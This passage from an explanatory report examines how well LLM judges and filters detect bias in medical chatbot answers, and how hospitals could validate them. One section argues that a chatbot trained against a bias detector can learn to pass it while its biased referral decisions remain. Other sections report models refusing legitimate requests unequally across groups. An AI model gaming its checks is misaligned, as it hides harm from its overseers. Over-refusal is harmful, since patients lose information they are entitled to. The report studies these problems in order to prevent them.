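Labels from another model create a further problem. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, tested whether LLM judges can find medical answers that omit something important. For one dataset, GPT-4.1 had produced the reference scores by checking answers against clinicians' written criteria. Judges that worked through the same criteria seemed excellent, with a 85–93% chance of ranking a randomly chosen incomplete answer as less complete than a complete one. On a second dataset, where clinicians had judged the omissions themselves, the same general method did no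 better than chance. The researchers excluded the first result because it mainly showed that one model agreed with another. (The judges also had to write their own criteria for the second dataset, which probably explains some of the difference.)

Labels are still useful. Specialists can settle questions of fact, and for tone and omissions developers can report the detector's agreement with each group of labellers separately, so that a hospital knows which group's judgement the detector matches most closely.

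### LLM judges and the models they grade

An LLM judge may have learned from much of the same text as the chatbot it grades. If both models learned the false claim that Black people have thicker skin, the chatbot will repeat it and the judge will pass it. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* calls this "shared ignorance". This is an argument rather than a measured effect, since none of the 49 studies in the review tested for it with judges trained on different data. But it is plausible, because all four commercial models that Omiye and colleagues tested in 2023 repeated some debunked race-based medicine.

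Most of the studies were poorly designed to detect such errors. Thirty-six used a GPT model from OpenAI as a judge, and 27 of those used no other family of models. Thirteen studies involved no human experts, and the rest involved a median of three.

Using several judges helps less than it seems to if they make the same mistakes. Let p be the chance that one judge is wrong. If three judges make independent errors, the chance that the majority is wrong is

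3p²(1 − p) + p³

If three judges are each wrong 15% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. The review also considers judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, in which case the majority is wrong about 11% of the time. A hospital would then pay for three judges but remove only about a quarter of the errors that a single judge makes. The correlation is a guess, based on a study in which pairs of models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong.

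#### The German benchmark

The evidence is better on whether LLM judges favour models like themselves. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had five language models answer 3,800 questions from flashcards that German medical students use. Ten physicians and nine LLM judges then marked the answers as correct or incorrect, or declined to judge.

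The table shows agreement with the physicians' majority on 200 of the questions, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For comparison, the first row shows how well one physician agreed with the other nine. The last two columns cover all 3,800 questions and show how often each rater declined to judge.

| Rater | Agreement | Declined, easiest questions | Declined, hardest questions |
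|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.71 | 2.7% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.69 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.62 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.54 | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.33 | 5.3% | 7.5% |

The best judge was almost as good as a physician at marking these answers, which is a strong point in favour of LLM judges. But the questions came from flashcards with known answers, and bias is usually much less clear-cut. The physicians themselves agreed far less about how difficult the questions were, which is a matter of opinion.

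A bigger concern for bias detection is that the two best judges never declined to give a verdict, while physicians declined more often as questions got harder. Whether an answer is justified in mentioning a patient's ethnicity can depend on facts that the judge doesn't have. A judge that always gives a verdict will hide that uncertainty from the compliance officer who reads its verdicts.

Four of the five models that judged their own answers rated them 8 to 16 percentage points more generously than judges from other families did. The fifth, a small Qwen model, was 4 points harsher. Judges also favoured another model from their own family in five of six comparisons. But some of the effect may be general leniency. The measure compares each judge only with other judges on the same answers, so a judge that is generous to every model would also seem to favour itself.

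#### The same verdict for different reasons

DeLucia and colleagues asked whether model judges and clinicians object to the same things. Llama 3.3, GPT-5 Mini and OpenBioLLM, a model with extra biomedical training, rated how complete medical answers were, using scales and checklists of varying detail. Rating completeness is close to detecting bias, because leaving out the social causes of poor health is one of the harms that Pfohl and colleagues asked raters to look for.

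Excluding the circular test, the judges ranked an incomplete answer below a complete one 49–66% of the time, where random guessing would give 50%. Clinicians using these judges to catch 90% of the incomplete answers would still have to read at least 90% of all the answers. The biomedical model did no better than the general ones.

Even when a judge model and a clinician both rated an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases and differed entirely in 30.2%. For example, the clinician faulted an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy for not warning against weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge model faulted it for not listing conditions that make exercise unsafe. Rewriting the answer to satisfy the judge model would have made it longer without fixing the problem the clinician found.

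GPT-5 Mini, itself one of the judges, compared the reasons, so these percentages may not be exact. Two clinicians might also object to different omissions, so the 24.6% would be easier to interpret next to the same figure for a pair of clinicians.

Other evidence is more favourable. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that LLM judges often agree moderately or strongly with experts, although reliability varies a lot between tasks. The smaller review found the highest agreement, 0.82 to 0.93, on structured tasks such as checking clinical documents. Agreement on complex reasoning was 0.47 to 0.71, but physicians often agreed no better with one another. An LLM judge therefore seems reasonable for extracting a decision from a chatbot's answer, such as whether it told the patient to see a doctor, but there is much less reason to trust it to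 judge whether the answer was biased.

### When a filter withholds information

A filter that reacts to the name of a group will withhold good answers from its members. An answer about HIV prevention for gay men, for example, usually has to mention gay men. Suppose, hypothetically, that a filter wrongly blocks 10% of harmless answers that mention them and 2% of other harmless answers. People asking about gay men's health would then lose good answers five times as often as everyone else. *Lost in Moderation* found this type of error in the filtering of online comments, and there is no obvious reason why medical answers would be exempt.

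Safety training also makes chatbots refuse some requests without a separate filter. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) tested whether these refusals depend on the group targeted. They inserted 41 groups into each of 800 harmful requests adapted from an existing dataset, such as a request for an essay on why a group shouldn't hold senior jobs. Averaged over the models, refusals were most common when the target was transgender, Mexican, Jewish or Muslim, and least common for men, women, Americans and Taoists. Only GPT-4o's refusals by gender showed no significant difference.

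Refusing these requests was correct, so the study shows unequal protection rather than lost information. It still shows that the group named in a request affects whether a model refuses.

In the health research study *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), researchers asked language models to identify themes in interviews with survivors of firearm violence. The models refused 44% of requests on average, most often over graphic descriptions. Explicit language and African American English also led to refusals, and one racial slur almost guaranteed them. The models often refused passages about race and sexual activity, topics central to the original research on young Black men.

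Refusals can also depend on who seems to be speaking. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had models answer a survey on abortion stigma as 627 invented women. A small Llama model refused for 8.1% of the White women and 75.0% of those whose race was "Other". The "Other" group must have been small, because the model refused for only about 9% of the women overall. No other model in the study refused at all. Some of the US women interviewed for *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) feared that chatbots would censor information on abortion and contraception in certain states, though their fears don't show that this happens.

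The problem may be shrinking. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) reports that refusal rates are generally approaching zero, and that GPT-4 and a Llama model gave career advice to every group tested, although the quality of the interaction still differed between groups. A hospital can avoid much of the harm by having the filter trigger a rewrite or a human review instead of a refusal, and by tracking how many blocked answers mention each group.

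### Training a model to pass the detector

Developers can also use a detector during training, by rewarding the chatbot for answers that the detector passes. The chatbot can then become too good at passing the detector. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tried several ways of making a small language model less toxic. They filtered its training data using scores from Google's Perspective, used a separate classifier to reject toxic outputs, and steered the model as it generated text. They also used Perspective to measure the result, which may make the data filter look more effective than it was.

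Before these changes, the model produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 44% of harmless prompts. With the strictest data filter and the output filter together, this fell to 1%. Human raters confirmed that the text was less toxic overall, but they often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained, probably because toxic text had become rare and false alarms made up more of what the detector still flagged. The changes also made the model worse at handling text about marginalised groups or in their dialects.

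Training against a detector could also remove biased wording and leave biased decisions in place. Suppose the training rewards

usefulness − λ × bias score

where the bias score comes from a classifier that reads one answer, and λ sets how much it counts. The chatbot described earlier refers 60% of group A and 45% of an equally ill group B to a doctor, and its answers are all polite. If the classifier gives every answer a score of about 0.02, the penalty is the same whichever patients the chatbot refers. Training would discourage rude answers but put no pressure on the 15-point gap. This is an argument about incentives, and the experiments closest to it measured word associations and not medical decisions.

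Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared Llama 3 before and after training to make it safe and helpful. When they asked whether it agreed with stereotypes about Black people, biased answers fell from 49.6% to 8.1%. When they asked it to pair the words "black" and "white" with good and bad things, such as a wallet and a revolver, biased answers rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found that openly stated bias also fell during training in two smaller Llama models, but hidden associations stayed about the same.

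The rise to 91.4% is weaker evidence of racism than it appears. "Black" is also a colour with gloomy associations, and tests of the model's internal representations suggested that it treated the word as a colour. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the trained model gave biased answers only 38.5% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Making a smaller Llama model represent the words as races reduced its biased answers from 97.3% to 71.2%. Teaching a medical model to ignore race may therefore not be the best way to make it fair.

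A developer who trains a model against one detector should test it with another, as Welbl and colleagues did for their output filter. The developer should also compare the model's decisions on counterfactual pairs before and after training. If the stereotypes disappear but the gap in referrals remains, the training has only made the bias harder to see.

### Tests that would justify trust

To test a detector, a hospital needs a set of answers from its own chatbot, or one very like it, to real patients' questions. The set should include biased answers that the chatbot produced by itself, because deliberately biased answers are probably easier to detect. It also needs harmless answers that mention race, disability or pregnancy for good medical reasons, and corrections that repeat a stereotype to reject it.

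The hospital should then measure the false positive and false negative rates separately for each group. Sabadin and colleagues found that counting only false positives can make the language a system handles worst look like the most fairly treated one, because a detector that rarely flags text in a language produces few false positives in it.

A hospital would need about 200 biased answers for each group to have an 80% chance of noticing that a detector misses 10% of biased answers about one group and 20% about another. If 1% of answers were biased, reviewers would have to read about 20,000 answers per group to find that many. Several hospitals could share that work, or use a red-teaming system to find likely cases and have people confirm them.

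Chance can also inflate the measured gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, as Sabadin and colleagues warn. Suppose a detector has a true miss rate of 10% for biased answers about each of eight groups, and the test has 100 such answers per group. By chance alone, the highest and lowest measured miss rates would typically differ by 8 or 9 percentage points. A hospital should therefore compare any gap with the one it would expect from a detector that is equally accurate for every group.

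The experts who supply the reference labels shouldn't know what the detector decided or which model wrote the answer. Otherwise they may follow the detector's verdict, which would make the measured agreement too high. They should also write down their reasons, so that the hospital can check whether the detector flags answers for the same reasons. The review that proposed MedJUDGE recommends adding experts until the measured agreement stops changing much, and measuring how well the experts agree with one another before comparing a judge with them. For bias, the panel should include patients from the groups concerned.

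Checks have to continue once the detector is in use, because a supplier can change the model without telling anyone. None of the 49 studies in the review tested whether a judge's verdicts stayed stable over time, and only one described a judge in routine use. The review suggests rerunning a fixed set of known cases and investigating if the results change by more than 5%, and holding a formal review if staff overrule more than 15% of the verdicts. These limits are reasonable starting points, but nobody has tested them in practice.

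A hospital can use the same method to estimate how many biased answers the detector misses, which is hard to measure from ordinary traffic when bias is rare. Each month, staff could send the detector 50 answers that experts have already judged biased, mixed in with real ones but never shown to patients. If the detector caught 45 in one month and only 35 in a later one, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and staff could check whether the supplier had changed the model.
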